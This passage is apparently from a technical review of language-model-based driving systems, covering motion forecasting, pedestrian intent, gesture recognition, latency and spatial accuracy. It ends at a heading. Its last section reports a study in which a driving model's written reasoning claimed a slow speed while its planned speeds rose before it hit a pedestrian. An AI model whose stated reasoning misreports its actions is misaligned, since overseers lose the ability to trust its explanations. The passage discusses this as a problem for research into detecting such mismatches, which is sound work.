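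Scores on Waymo's rare scenes can't show how often stopping would be an adequate response. If the car keeps moving in all three rated paths, a plan that brakes to a halt is far from each of them and scores 4, even if stopping would have been safe. A fairer measure would record how often a cautious stop avoids harm and how often it creates a new hazard or blocks the road.

A general model can also make matters worse by confidently misreading an unfamiliar scene. Seo and Joa give an example from NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should change lanes where no lane change was available, then planned to leave the recorded path. They cite earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving VLA's written explanations matched the scene.

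Their controller adjusts how strongly the explanation affects the plan. At each flow-matching step, the system calculates the direction to move in with the explanation (*v*<sub>with</sub>) and without it (*v*<sub>without</sub>), and combines them:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

Setting *w* to 0 removes the explanation's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original model. The controller learns to choose *w* at each step based on the model's calculations so far. Seo and Joa tested each version in 300 simulated scenes.

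| Use of the written explanation | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 243 | 21 |
| Half strength | 254 | 10 |
| Full strength, the original model | 252 | 13 |
| Strength chosen by the controller | 262 | 7 |

The explanations were useful overall, since the car had more collisions without them, although a model trained to plan with an explanation may also drive worse just because the explanation is missing. The best results came from following the explanations selectively. Ang and colleagues found something similar when they let a fast planner ignore a language model's guidance. Each version drove each scene only once, so the difference between half and full strength could easily be due to chance, but the controller's lead over the original model is larger.

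## Reading and predicting human behaviour

On a busy street, the software has to anticipate other people every few seconds. It has to forecast movement, such as whether a cyclist will swing out round a stopped van, and read deliberate signals, such as a police officer's raised hand. It also has to negotiate, as when two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one and each driver's best move depends on what the other does.

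The evidence on whether language models read and predict human behaviour better than networks trained only on traffic data differs from task to task. Developers might expect language models to be better at every task because they have learned from a huge number of written accounts of how people behave.

### Forecasting movement

Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, borrowed the method of language models without using any language. Their model, one of the two that Waymo later compared with EMMA, takes in the map, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. It then writes out the next eight seconds as motion tokens. Each token is a small step chosen from 169 options, made up of 13 values in each of two directions. Every half-second of predicted time, each road user gets a new token:

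$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Here *a* is the token for road user *n* at step *t*, *A*<sub><*t*</sub> is everything all the road users have done before then, and *S* is the scene. Suppose that in one run the cyclist's first tokens take her towards the middle of the road. The model uses this to pick the oncoming car's next token, and will probably slow the car down. In another run she stays by the kerb and the car keeps its speed. The full system does 512 runs with each of eight trained copies of the model, then groups the results into six joint forecasts and gives each a probability.

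MotionLM's forecasts were more plausible when it let road users react to one another. Their predicted paths overlapped at a rate of 2.9 per cent in joint forecasts, compared with 4.0 per cent when the model forecast each road user separately. In 2023 MotionLM took first place in Waymo's interaction challenge. Its mean average precision, which rewards a model for being confident in the forecasts that come true, was 0.218, against 0.205 for the previous leader.

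MotionLM receives each person as a box with a position, size and speed, so it can't use a glance over the shoulder. *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds visual information from cameras. It divides the scene into road users, patches of ground and other objects, and uses lidar to work out which camera pixels belong to each. A pretrained image network turns the pixels into features, and another network combines these with the object's shape and its movement over the past second to produce a single vector. Training determines what the vector holds, so it can capture posture as well as position. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's cars use some form of this method.

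Adding these vectors to a version of Wayformer, Waymo's other specialised forecaster, raised its score on a more lenient form of the same measure from 0.411 to 0.438. Posture doesn't seem to be the main reason, because leaving out the vectors for road users lowered the score only from 0.432 to 0.427 in a version that used a single moment of sensor data. Mu and colleagues suggest that the box is usually enough to predict how something will move. An average over all traffic could still hide the few moments when a glance matters, and the paper shows one scene in which MoST predicted that a cyclist might suddenly cross.

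Of the image networks tested, CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, scored 0.427. DINO v2, which learned from pictures alone, scored 0.429, and SAM, which learned to outline objects, scored 0.432. Learning from captions brought no visible advantage.

The winner of Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge was also a specialised network. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in how forecasting models learn. A recording shows only one outcome, so if the cyclist waited, a model that must make six forecasts may produce six versions of her waiting. The paper's model makes its forecasts in order, each depending on the earlier ones. Training rewards the first forecast that comes close to what happened and lowers the model's confidence in the rest, so later forecasts do better if they cover a different outcome, such as her pulling out.

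The best of its six forecasts was on average 0.77 metres from the real movements, compared with 0.89 for MotionLM, although the two results come from different rounds of the challenge. In 38 per cent of cases, none of the six was close enough to count as a hit. Specialised forecasters lead this challenge, and Waymo's scaling study suggests they will keep improving with more computation, but they still often fail to predict what people do.

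### Asking a language model about the people in view

A language model might still notice things that a forecaster misses. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this at Waymo by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash about each road user. For a vehicle, they asked whether it was an emergency vehicle, whether it was signalling, and whether it would turn, slow down or stop in the next three seconds. For a pedestrian, they asked about scooters and skateboards and whether the person was about to cross. Software turned the answers into a vector *z*, which the forecaster added to its own features *f* for that road user:

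$$f' = f + \alpha z$$

A small network sets *α*, between −1 and 1, so the forecaster can give little weight to answers that tend not to help.

The error of the best of Wayformer's six forecasts fell from 0.539 to 0.528 metres, or by 2 per cent. On the hardest tenth of scenes the improvement was 8 per cent, but this figure overstates the method's benefit. Luo and colleagues picked the scenes where Wayformer alone had done worst, so some of the gain would have appeared with any second model, just as pupils with the lowest marks in one exam tend to do better in the next. Mu and colleagues chose their hard scenes more fairly, using the errors of both models, and MoST's vectors raised the precision score on those scenes by 12 per cent.

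Gemini's guesses about intentions added almost nothing. The scores were practically the same when the method used only its answers about vehicle type and signals. The benefit seems to have come more from recognising an ambulance or a blinking indicator than from inferring what the driver wanted. That would also explain why the method still helped when the answers were two seconds old, since a vehicle's type doesn't change in that time. Newer models may add more. On nuScenes, the gain was larger with Gemini 1.5 Pro than with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

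### Will the pedestrian cross?

Many researchers study the narrower question of whether a particular pedestrian is about to step into the road. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, describe a dedicated model that predicts this one to two seconds ahead. One part of the model extrapolates the pedestrian's position and the car's speed. Another processes camera images with the pedestrian's past and predicted positions drawn on them. A third uses a simple diagram of the pedestrian's position relative to the road, the pavement, two vehicles and two other people. Landry and Akhloufi report the best results so far on PIE and JAAD, the two most widely used collections of dashcam video for this task.

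High scores on JAAD can mean very little. Its subset of people who behave as if they might cross contains 495 pedestrians who cross and 191 who don't. A program that always answered "yes" would be right about 72 per cent of them and have an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 balances missed crossings against false alarms and has a maximum of 1). *ACIT* (2025) reports 70 per cent and 0.79 for its dedicated model. The model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) gets 74 per cent and 0.83. The test clips may contain a slightly different mix, but neither model is clearly more accurate than always answering "yes". On the full JAAD dataset, where most people aren't crossing, the 2026 model gets 91 per cent right, compared with about 82 per cent for always answering "no".

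One or two seconds' warning is also often too little. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 kilometres an hour, so they studied the PIE recordings up to four seconds before each crossing. Four seconds ahead, 38 per cent of the people who will cross are moving towards the road, but so are 30 per cent of those who won't. Head direction is much more informative, with 73 per cent of the people who will cross turning their heads towards the road, compared with 37 per cent of the others.

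Vinkestijn and You fine-tuned a VLM with 32 billion parameters on examples from PIE, with a prompt that tells it to check the pedestrian's head, the traffic light, other people crossing and similar cues. They then combined its estimate *q* with the estimate *p* from TrEP, a specialised network that follows the pedestrian's position and the car's speed:

$$s = \beta p + (1-\beta)\,q$$

When predicting three seconds ahead, the pair was 3 percentage points more accurate than the best specialised model. On JAAD, which none of the models had trained on, the researchers measured how often a model rated a pedestrian who would cross as more likely to cross than one who wouldn't. At four seconds, the VLM alone did this 63 per cent of the time and the best specialised model 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

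This result is the strongest evidence so far that language models understand people better, but the advantage may come from the images rather than from language. TrEP gets no picture of the pedestrian, so it has no information about which way her head is turned. A specialised network trained on head direction would be a fairer comparison. General knowledge alone wasn't enough in earlier work that Vinkestijn and You cite, where GPT-4V, with no training on the task, did worse than specialised models on JAAD.

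### Hand signals

Pedestrians rarely signal to drivers on purpose. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites a figure of 2.7 per cent of crossings. But an officer's signal can override a traffic light, so a car that misreads the signal can do serious harm. Waymo lists interpreting hand signals at a collision as an example use of its vision-language model, but has not published how accurately the model reads them.

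Bossen and colleagues tested three VLMs that can run offline on a single computer. One actor performed eight signals indoors against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. The models received eight frames at a time, covering about a quarter of a second, and assigned them to one of nine categories, including stop, reverse, follow and hail. For comparison, the researchers sorted descriptions written by licensed drivers into the same categories.

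| Source of the answer | Accuracy, % | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions | 72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15 | 0.14 |

Even Qwen2's 33 per cent overstates its ability, because it answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 samples. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times. VideoLLaMA3 recognised those two signals fairly well but mistook "reverse" for "stop". Every model's training text must include many explanations of what these gestures mean, so the models probably failed to recognise the movements. Very short clips made the task hard for people too. The models are now old and the test used only eight videos of one actor, so it needs repeating with current models before anyone uses it to judge VLMs.

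A dedicated program can do well with very simple methods. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, used existing software to find 17 points on the body, such as the wrists, shoulders and hips. To make people of different sizes comparable, they measured each point *p* from the middle of the hips *c* and divided by the size of the torso *s*:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p - c}{s}$$

The researchers used these points to calculate 76 numbers, including the average height of each hand and how fast it moved. A random forest, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, sorted the clips into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture" with 87 per cent accuracy. Without the measurements of movement, accuracy fell to 83 per cent, and the method had most trouble with "stop", which looks very like a hand raised in thanks, so a car that confused the two might keep going when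 told to stop.

The 87 per cent result shows that software can recognise common gestures without being trained on language, if it has a clear view. It isn't directly comparable with the VLMs' results, because Mahdi and colleagues used four categories instead of nine, trained on examples from the same collection, and cut each of their 180 clips down to the person and the gesture.

### Forty metres away, and signalling to someone else

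On the road the view is often much worse. The height *h* of an object in an image, in pixels, is roughly

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

where *H* is its real height, *d* is its distance and *f* depends on the camera. For an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, *f* is 960. An officer 1.8 metres tall and 40 metres away is then about 43 pixels high, and a hand 10 centimetres across covers between two and three pixels. At 1.5 metres, roughly the distance in Bossen and colleagues' test, the same hand covers 64.

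VLMs often shrink images to save time, which makes this worse. In Alpamayo-R1, each image token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. If developers shrank the picture of the officer to the model's image width of 448 pixels, the officer would be ten pixels tall and could fit inside one patch. A telephoto camera helps, and so does cropping the image around each person, as Luo and colleagues did for Gemini. Specialised systems struggle too, because software that finds the points of the body often fails on small, distant pedestrians. For both kinds of model, better cameras and sharper images may help more than a better understanding of gestures.

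The car also has to work out whom the officer is addressing. An officer at a junction may hold back the car with one arm while waving a bus through with the other. Bossen and colleagues filmed two combined signals like this but scored only the part meant for the camera. Mahdi and colleagues used only clips filmed from the front. So neither test shows whether a model can recognise that a signal is for someone else. That would require knowing which way the officer is facing, where the other vehicles are and which of them could obey.

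Training on recorded driving won't necessarily teach a model that a police officer's signals take priority over a traffic light. If an officer waves traffic forward while the light is green, the recording doesn't show whether the driver obeyed the officer or the light. A language model has the advantage of having already learned this rule. Bossen and colleagues have also released 18 videos of police directing traffic during a bicycle race, filmed by four cameras on a moving car. Once someone labels them, they would make a much more realistic test.

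### Negotiating for space

Suppose the car meets an oncoming driver at a gap that only one of them can use. If the car goes first and the other driver gives way, it saves 5 seconds. If neither gives way, both have to stop and one has to reverse, which costs 20 seconds. (These numbers are invented, and the car can always stop in time.) With a probability *p* that the other driver gives way, the expected saving is

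$$5p - 20(1-p) = 25p - 20$$

so going first is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.8. A language model may know that the other driver is supposed to give way. But if only 60 per cent of drivers on that street do so, the car should wait. The probability also depends on the car's own behaviour. If edging forward raises it to 90 per cent, the car should edge forward.

If developers fix the car's own plan, a forecasting model can predict how other road users will respond to it. In one example from the MotionLM paper, the model predicted that a pedestrian would most likely cross the road when it considered the pedestrian alone. When it also took into account a turning vehicle, it predicted that the pedestrian would wait.

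This method can go badly wrong if the forecaster confuses cause and effect. Cars in a queue tend to set off together, so in recordings where the rear car moves forward, the one in front has usually moved too. A model given the rear car's whole plan in advance may predict that the car in front will move, and accept a plan to drive into it. MotionLM avoids this error by letting road users react only to what has already happened. When Seff and colleagues removed this restriction, the model's precision score rose from 0.410 to 0.427, although its forecasts had become less suitable for planning.

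Researchers have begun to describe interactions between road users in language. *WOMD-Reasoning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) provides three million questions and answers about interactions and intentions, based on the Waymo recordings that MotionLM also used. The 2025 conference version includes a model, Motion-LLaVA, and suggests using the data to predict interactions and to plan in line with traffic rules. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset on how people interpret pedestrians' intentions as a scene develops. Such data could teach a model to explain why one driver should wait for another, but the model might not merge any better, because an explanation doesn't determine how far to edge forward or when to give up.

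Developers need tests in which other road users react to the car. NAVSIM replays traffic, so an oncoming driver never gives way because the car edged forward. In Bench2Drive, programs control the traffic, and a car might learn to exploit a program that always brakes. SteerVLA's gains on Bench2Drive's blocked roads hint that written instructions help a car predict what other drivers will do, since getting round an obstacle can mean finding a gap in oncoming traffic. But the gains could also come simply from deciding to go round.

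A better experiment would run the same driving network with and without a language model's advice among road users who react realistically. It would count collisions, standoffs and the times the car forced someone else to brake hard. The road users would also have to behave as people do around driverless cars. Mahdi and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians used gestures in 70 per cent of their encounters with self-driving cars, far more often than people do in ordinary traffic. Pedestrians in a headset may exaggerate, but if people on real streets do anything similar, neither web text nor recordings of human drivers will have prepared a model for it.

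## Reaction time and spatial accuracy

Correctly predicting that a cyclist will swing out is of little use if the car reacts too late or misjudges how far away she is. Critics say language models respond slowly and judge distance poorly. Both criticisms are fair for today's models, but engineers are quickly fixing some of the causes.

### Why a language model is slow

A VLA such as Alpamayo-R1 produces each plan in four stages. It encodes the camera images, processes all the input tokens together and stores the results (engineers call this prefill), writes its reasoning, and runs the action head. If the model writes *n* tokens and the action head takes *S* steps, the total delay is

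$$T = T_{\text{images}} + T_{\text{prefill}} + n\,t_{\text{token}} + S\,t_{\text{step}}$$

Images produce a great many tokens. At 160 per image, the default in *Alpamayo-R1*, seven cameras produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment and 4,480 for four moments. The chip can at least process these in parallel. It can't do that when writing text, because each token depends on the ones before it, and for every new token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. The time per token is therefore at least

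$$t_{\text{token}} \ge \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}}{\text{memory speed}}$$

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, and its memory delivers 1,600 gigabytes a second (these figures are invented). Because the model must read all the weights from memory for each token, a token takes at least 10 milliseconds, however fast the chip does arithmetic. A 40-token reasoning trace therefore takes at least 400 milliseconds.

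A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second travels 12 metres in that time. It travels 3 metres in 99 milliseconds, which is NVIDIA's figure for the whole of Alpamayo-R1. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so a delay of 12 metres matters a good deal and one of 3 metres fairly little. While the model is working, the car keeps following its previous plan, so it can't yet respond to a cyclist who has just come into view.

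The car also keeps following each plan until the next one is ready. If the model takes time *T* to produce a plan and starts again immediately, the images used for the current plan are between *T* and 2*T* old, or 1.5*T* on average. For a 99-millisecond model, the average is about 150 milliseconds, in which the car travels about 4.5 metres.

### Average and worst-case delay

A model that usually responds quickly can still be dangerous if it is occasionally very slow. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports response times for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in the laboratory and on a computer in an electric van. The median delay was 959 milliseconds in the laboratory. In the van, with the same type of graphics chip but the vehicle's other software also running, the median was 2,014 milliseconds, and one response in twenty took longer than 3,452. A car moving at 30 metres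 a second travels 29, 60 and 104 metres during those three delays. Leaving the van's display tools on raised the median to 4,531 milliseconds.

Alpamayo's delay varies partly because it writes more for some scenes. DriveVLA-W0, which Huang and colleagues class as a world model, had a median delay of 598 milliseconds in the van and a 95th percentile of 606. Engineers can design around a consistent delay of about 600 milliseconds much more easily than one that is usually two seconds and sometimes well over three.

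Timing only the network also leaves out part of the delay. DriveVA, which predicts video, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.50 seconds passed between reading the newest camera frame and finishing the plan. The difference came from converting images and waiting for the next frame. The plan in use was typically based on images 2.26 seconds old.

The harm a late plan does depends on what the car does in the meantime, and repeating an old steering command evidently does more harm than replanning from an old image. On Bench2Drive, Huang and colleagues gave models 500 milliseconds to respond and repeated the last command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo, a VLA that needs about 600 milliseconds on their chip, collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes. The researchers then froze the camera images for up to three seconds at a time but let the models replan with the car's current speed and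 position, and collisions stayed close to normal.

LTF, a specialised three-camera model, drove the van along a 143-metre route at no more than 4 metres a second. It finished all five trips without added delay, and all three when the researchers held back each plan for an extra second. With two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. The van could tolerate a one-second delay only because it was moving so slowly. At motorway speed, a car travels 30 metres in that time.

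Models that leave out language aren't always fast. In the same laboratory tests, LTF and three other specialised models took 63 to 85 milliseconds, but UniAD took 722 and the similar VAD took 567. World-action models can be slow too. *SV-WAM* (2026) describes one that plans only about twice a second on an H800, a data-centre chip. It doesn't predict future video when it drives, because the prediction raises the delay to 848 milliseconds on a related chip.

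### Four seconds or 99 milliseconds

Published delays for the Alpamayo models differ by a factor of about 40. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) timed Alpamayo 1, the released version of Alpamayo-R1, on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer. The model took about four seconds to plan one trajectory. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, on an RTX PRO 6000, a much faster workstation card. NVIDIA made its own measurement on the same type of card.

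| Stage, times in milliseconds | Alpamayo 1, DGX Spark | Alpamayo 1.5, workstation card | NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 test, workstation card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the inputs | 250 | – | – |
| Encoding the images | 1,100–2,000, including prefill | 87 | 3 |
| Prefill | see above | 165 | 17 |
| Writing the reasoning | 1,100–2,000 | 272 | 70 |
| Producing the trajectory | 650 | 193 | 9 |
| Total | about 4,000 | 717 | 99 |

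In the first column, the writing time is the usual length of 11 to 20 tokens divided by the measured speed of 10 tokens a second. The time for images and prefill is the total minus the writing time.

Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from the chip, since Alpamayo 1 itself took 704 milliseconds on the workstation card. NVIDIA's time is another seven times shorter, which the chip can't explain. NVIDIA's test used five refinement steps, while Li and colleagues' test used eight. Most of NVIDIA's experiments also used two cameras, while the released model takes 16 images from four cameras. The best clue is the time per token, which was 1.75 milliseconds for the 40 tokens NVIDIA's version wrote and about 18 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5. Since this time depends mostly on how much data the chip has to read, NVIDIA probably timed a much smaller model, used lower precision,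 or both. Its breakdown doesn't give the model's size, but several of its other experiments used a model with half a billion parameters.

NVIDIA says road tests confirmed the 99-millisecond response time. That is plausible for a small version on a workstation card, but it doesn't show that the released ten-billion-parameter model can respond as quickly in an ordinary car. On Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's compact computer for robots and similar machines, Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.77 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 113 metres.

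Jeon and colleagues also redesigned the software around Alpamayo 1. When developers ask for several trajectories, the model normally processes the images and writes its reasoning separately for each one. The redesigned software does this once and shares the result. It also stops the action head from repeatedly copying about 454 megabytes of stored results into new memory, and records the action head's sequence of chip commands so that the computer can replay them all at once. The time for six trajectories fell by 69 per cent, from 13.33 to 4.10 seconds, with little change in accuracy. For a single trajectory, only the action head got faster, from 0.65 to 0.47 seconds, which saves 0.18 seconds out of four.

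### Ways to speed it up

**Reusing work.** Li and colleagues made Alpamayo 1.5 nearly five times faster by cutting unnecessary computation at every stage. The model's input is the last four frames from each of four cameras, so 12 of its 16 images are repeated from the previous run. Storing the results for those images cut encoding and prefill time by about two thirds. This made the plans less accurate until the researchers retrained the action head to use the stored results. They also found that the middle steps of flow matching hardly change direction, so the action head can skip four of its eight calculations and reuse an earlier result.

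The large model generates its text with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next eight tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that fit its own predictions. It kept 5.6 tokens per pass on average, so a typical 16-token trace needed about three passes instead of 16. This works well because driving explanations are short and formulaic.

**Lower precision.** Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 lets the chip read much less data per token. Li and colleagues left the action head at 16 bits because small numerical errors affect trajectories more than they affect text. After all the other changes, lower precision reduced the total from 176 to 151 milliseconds. At 30 metres a second, the car covers 4.5 metres in that time, compared with 21.5 metres with the original model.

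The faster model's single planned path was slightly closer to the human driver's than the original model's was, but the best of its six paths was slightly further away. In 100 simulated scenes, its collision rate fell from 19 to 15 per cent and its off-road rate from 41 to 32 per cent, while its wrong-lane rate rose from 45 to 51 per cent. The changes evidently didn't make the driving worse overall, but that isn't very reassuring because the original model drove so badly in these scenes.

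Developers can shorten reaction time by reducing the number of tokens a model uses. One way is to compress the images. With one encoder that NVIDIA tried, a version of the model used 8 tokens per image instead of 160, and its planning error was 2 per cent lower. Another way is to leave out written reasoning. In NVIDIA's test, a version without it took 29 milliseconds instead of 99, though NVIDIA's models planned better on difficult scenes when they wrote explanations. Hidden reasoning, which uses internal codes instead of words, may need fewer tokens, but it still takes time if the model generates them one after another. Even on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, the model in *FactorDrive* (2026), which reasons in several steps, takes 3.46 seconds on average.

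**Reasoning only when needed.** BLUE, which lets SimLingo write text only when it is likely to help, cut the average delay from 1,397 to 550 milliseconds on Ling and colleagues' hardware. The worst case improves far less than the average, because frames with text still take about as long as before. These frames also tend to come in unbroken stretches, so the car may be slow to respond throughout a difficult manoeuvre. *SlackDrive* (2026) addresses the deadline directly by choosing how much computation to use for each frame according to how busy the chip is.

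**Pruning.** Developers can also delete parts of a trained network. In November 2026, Kim, Son and colleagues, in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, did this to Alpamayo 1.5 without retraining it. For each small unit *u*, they estimated how much the training loss would change without it. They imagined a dial *α*<sub>u</sub> on the unit's output, set to 1, and calculated how steeply the loss *L*<sub>k</sub> on driving clip *k* would respond to a slight turn. The unit's importance is the average size of that response over 100 clips:

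$$\text{importance of } u = \frac{|s_1| + |s_2| + \dots + |s_{100}|}{100}, \qquad s_k = \frac{dL_k}{d\alpha_u}$$

They did this once for the loss on the written reasoning and once for the loss on the trajectory. In the later layers, the units that mattered often differed between the two. Their method therefore keeps any language-model unit that ranks highly on either measure. The driving scores in the table come from simulation, and they rise with progress and fall with collisions and leaving the road.

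| Parameters removed | Error of best of six paths, metres | Questions about road scenes, % | Driving score, 150 scenes | Driving score, 100 hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 73.2 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 24%, all from the VLM | 0.95 | 68.8 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 30%, all from the VLM | 1.24 | 47.4 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 39.4%, from the VLM and action head | 0.95 | – | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The version with 39.4 per cent removed was 1.37 times as fast (978 milliseconds instead of 1,342) and used 37 per cent less memory. Most of the extra cut came from deleting about 94 per cent of one kind of unit in the action head, which barely affected the planned paths.

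The strangest result came from the 30 per cent version, which had the best driving scores in simulation even though its paths were further from the human driver's. It had also lost much of its understanding of road scenes, since always answering "yes" would have scored 37.6 on the questions. Luck may explain some of its driving scores, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that general scene understanding makes Alpamayo drive well, at least in these scenes.

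### Faster chips and what they can't fix

The same Alpamayo 1.5 software took 1,892 milliseconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card and 878 on an RTX 5090, which is two generations newer. The newer card roughly halved the delay, while Li and colleagues' changes made the model four to six times faster on every chip they tried.

Waymo designs some of its own chips. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), these perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, combining data from lidar, radar and 13 cameras. All the computing for real-time driving happens in the car. The computer has two halves that normally share the work, and if one fails, the other takes over. The driving software presumably then has to run on half the computing power, which leaves less for a large language model.

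Waymo measures the whole delay from camera input to movement of the controls, which is the right thing to measure. It says it has reduced this delay "across every percentile", which includes the slowest responses, but it gives no figure in milliseconds and doesn't say how long its VLM takes.

Waymo also says that its computing power has grown 20-fold in eight years. With all of Li and colleagues' changes, Alpamayo 1.5 takes 944 milliseconds on Jetson Thor, about six times as long as on the workstation card. At Waymo's rate of growth, a compact computer would match the workstation card's current speed in about five years, provided that memory speeds rose as quickly and developers didn't use the extra power for bigger models. Delays from encoding images, prefill and the action head should keep falling as chips and software improve.

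Writing in sequence is harder to speed up because each pass through the network has to wait for the one before. Faster memory shortens each pass, and speculative decoding reduces the number of passes by having a draft model guess ahead, but the remaining passes still have to run in order. Speculative decoding also works best when the text is predictable. The draft model will probably guess wrong more often in a strange scene, so the reasoning could take longest in the situations for which developers want it. This limit applies to models that have to finish writing before they steer. A VLA that writes nothing avoids it, as does a design in which a fast network drives while a language model reasons.

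### Coordinates written as text

Spatial accuracy is a separate problem. EMMA, Waymo's research model, writes positions as text, such as "1.72, 0.01". In ordinary language-model training, the penalty depends only on how much probability the model gave to the correct token. If the right answer is 1.72, a model whose most likely answer is 9.72 can get the same penalty as one whose most likely answer is 1.73, although the first is off by eight metres and the second by a centimetre.

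Rounding is another difficulty. A controller can work out the acceleration *a* from three successive positions along the road, *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂, separated by a time Δ*t*:

$$a = \frac{x_2 - 2x_1 + x_0}{\Delta t^2}$$

Rounding each position to the nearest centimetre can make the top of the fraction wrong by up to 2 centimetres. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, the acceleration can then be wrong by up to 2 metres per second squared, enough for passengers to feel the car lurch. EMMA's positions are 0.2 seconds apart, which reduces the maximum error to 0.5 metres per second squared. Controllers smooth out much of this error, but smoothing can also dampen a sudden, necessary swerve.

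A continuous action head avoids both problems because it outputs numbers directly rather than as digits, and its training penalises large errors more than small ones. It is also much quicker. In NVIDIA's test, Alpamayo-R1's head took 9 milliseconds to produce a trajectory, while writing the same trajectory as 127 tokens took 222 milliseconds. NVIDIA also compared the head with a version that used only six compressed tokens. In simulation, the car drove an average of 1.27 kilometres (±0.34) between incidents that were its fault with the continuous head, and 0.59 kilometres (±0.17) with the tokens.

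An action head can't correct a mistake about where things are. If the model places a cyclist a metre further to the right than she is, the car will follow a smooth path that passes a metre too close to her.

### Judging distance and motion from images

A single camera doesn't measure distance, so the software has to infer it from clues such as apparent size. In the hand-signal example, where the police officer is 40 metres away, misjudging the officer's height in the image by one pixel puts the distance out by about a metre, or by more than four metres if the VLM first shrinks the image to 448 pixels across. Speed is even harder to estimate. If two distance estimates half a second apart are each wrong by a metre in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 4 metres a second. Specialised camera models face the same difficulty, though networks reduce such errors by using the road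 surface, several cameras and many frames.

The most recent real-car test suggests that general-purpose models still struggle to judge position. When Ramabadran and colleagues built the cone-course test, they first asked the models for paths in metres or for curvatures. The models judged absolute distance too poorly to use these units, so the researchers let them set the steering as a percentage and compare it with what the car did. Even then, a common mistake was misreading which side of a line of cones the lane was on. The median wait before a movement command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. These models had probably not been trained to drive and ran through ordinary agent software, so the test is a poor guide to the speed or accuracy of a VLM that a developer has adapted for a car.

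Training can teach a VLM to draw accurate boxes around road users, as it did with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, but an accurate box doesn't give the distance to the road user inside it.

A wide view seems to matter more for steering than a sharp one. Huang and colleagues cut the edges off images in one test and lowered the resolution in another, leaving the same number of pixels in both. In both specialised models and VLAs, losing the edges changed the planned path 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as losing resolution. The reason is clearest on turns, where even a moderate crop cut out the place the car would be two seconds later 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers blacked out LTF's two side cameras in the van, the van left its lane on both trips.

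### What lidar adds

Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of laser light. If the pulse returns after a time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

so an echo from a cyclist 40 metres away arrives after about 267 billionths of a second. The measurement doesn't depend on knowing how tall she is or on having enough daylight to see her. It also gives the software a better basis for estimating her speed, which radar can measure more directly.

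This advantage is surprisingly hard to find in benchmark scores. When Huang and colleagues tested both models on NAVSIM, TransFuser scored 83.4 with three cameras and lidar, and LTF scored 84.1 with three cameras alone. Perhaps cameras are good enough for most of NAVSIM's scenes, and precise distances matter mainly in the dark or when a gap is very tight. TFv6 drove better on Bench2Drive with lidar and radar, but that version also had a larger image network. Waymo uses lidar in every car and has published no comparison without it.

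Most of the VLAs in these tests use only cameras because their developers chose to, but a system that contains a language model can also use lidar, as AutoMoT does. AutoMoT scored 87.3 on Bench2Drive, lower than BLUE, which uses a single camera.

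## Whether stated reasoning and camera images determine the driving

A VLA's stated reasoning can contradict the driving it plans. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a simulated drive by a VLA called MindDrive. In all five frames shown, MindDrive generated text saying it was keeping to a slow or moderate speed, while the speeds it planned were rising. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames.

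Software can detect a mismatch like that by comparing the text with the plan, but agreement between them doesn't show that the text helped cause the action. The model may have worked out the path from the images and the car's speed, and written a sentence that happens to fit. Correcting the sentence would then not change the driving, and reading it after a crash would reveal little about why the car braked.

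To test whether the stated reasoning determines the driving, researchers replace the reasoning text, keep the images and all other inputs the same, and measure how far the planned path moves.

### Replacing the words

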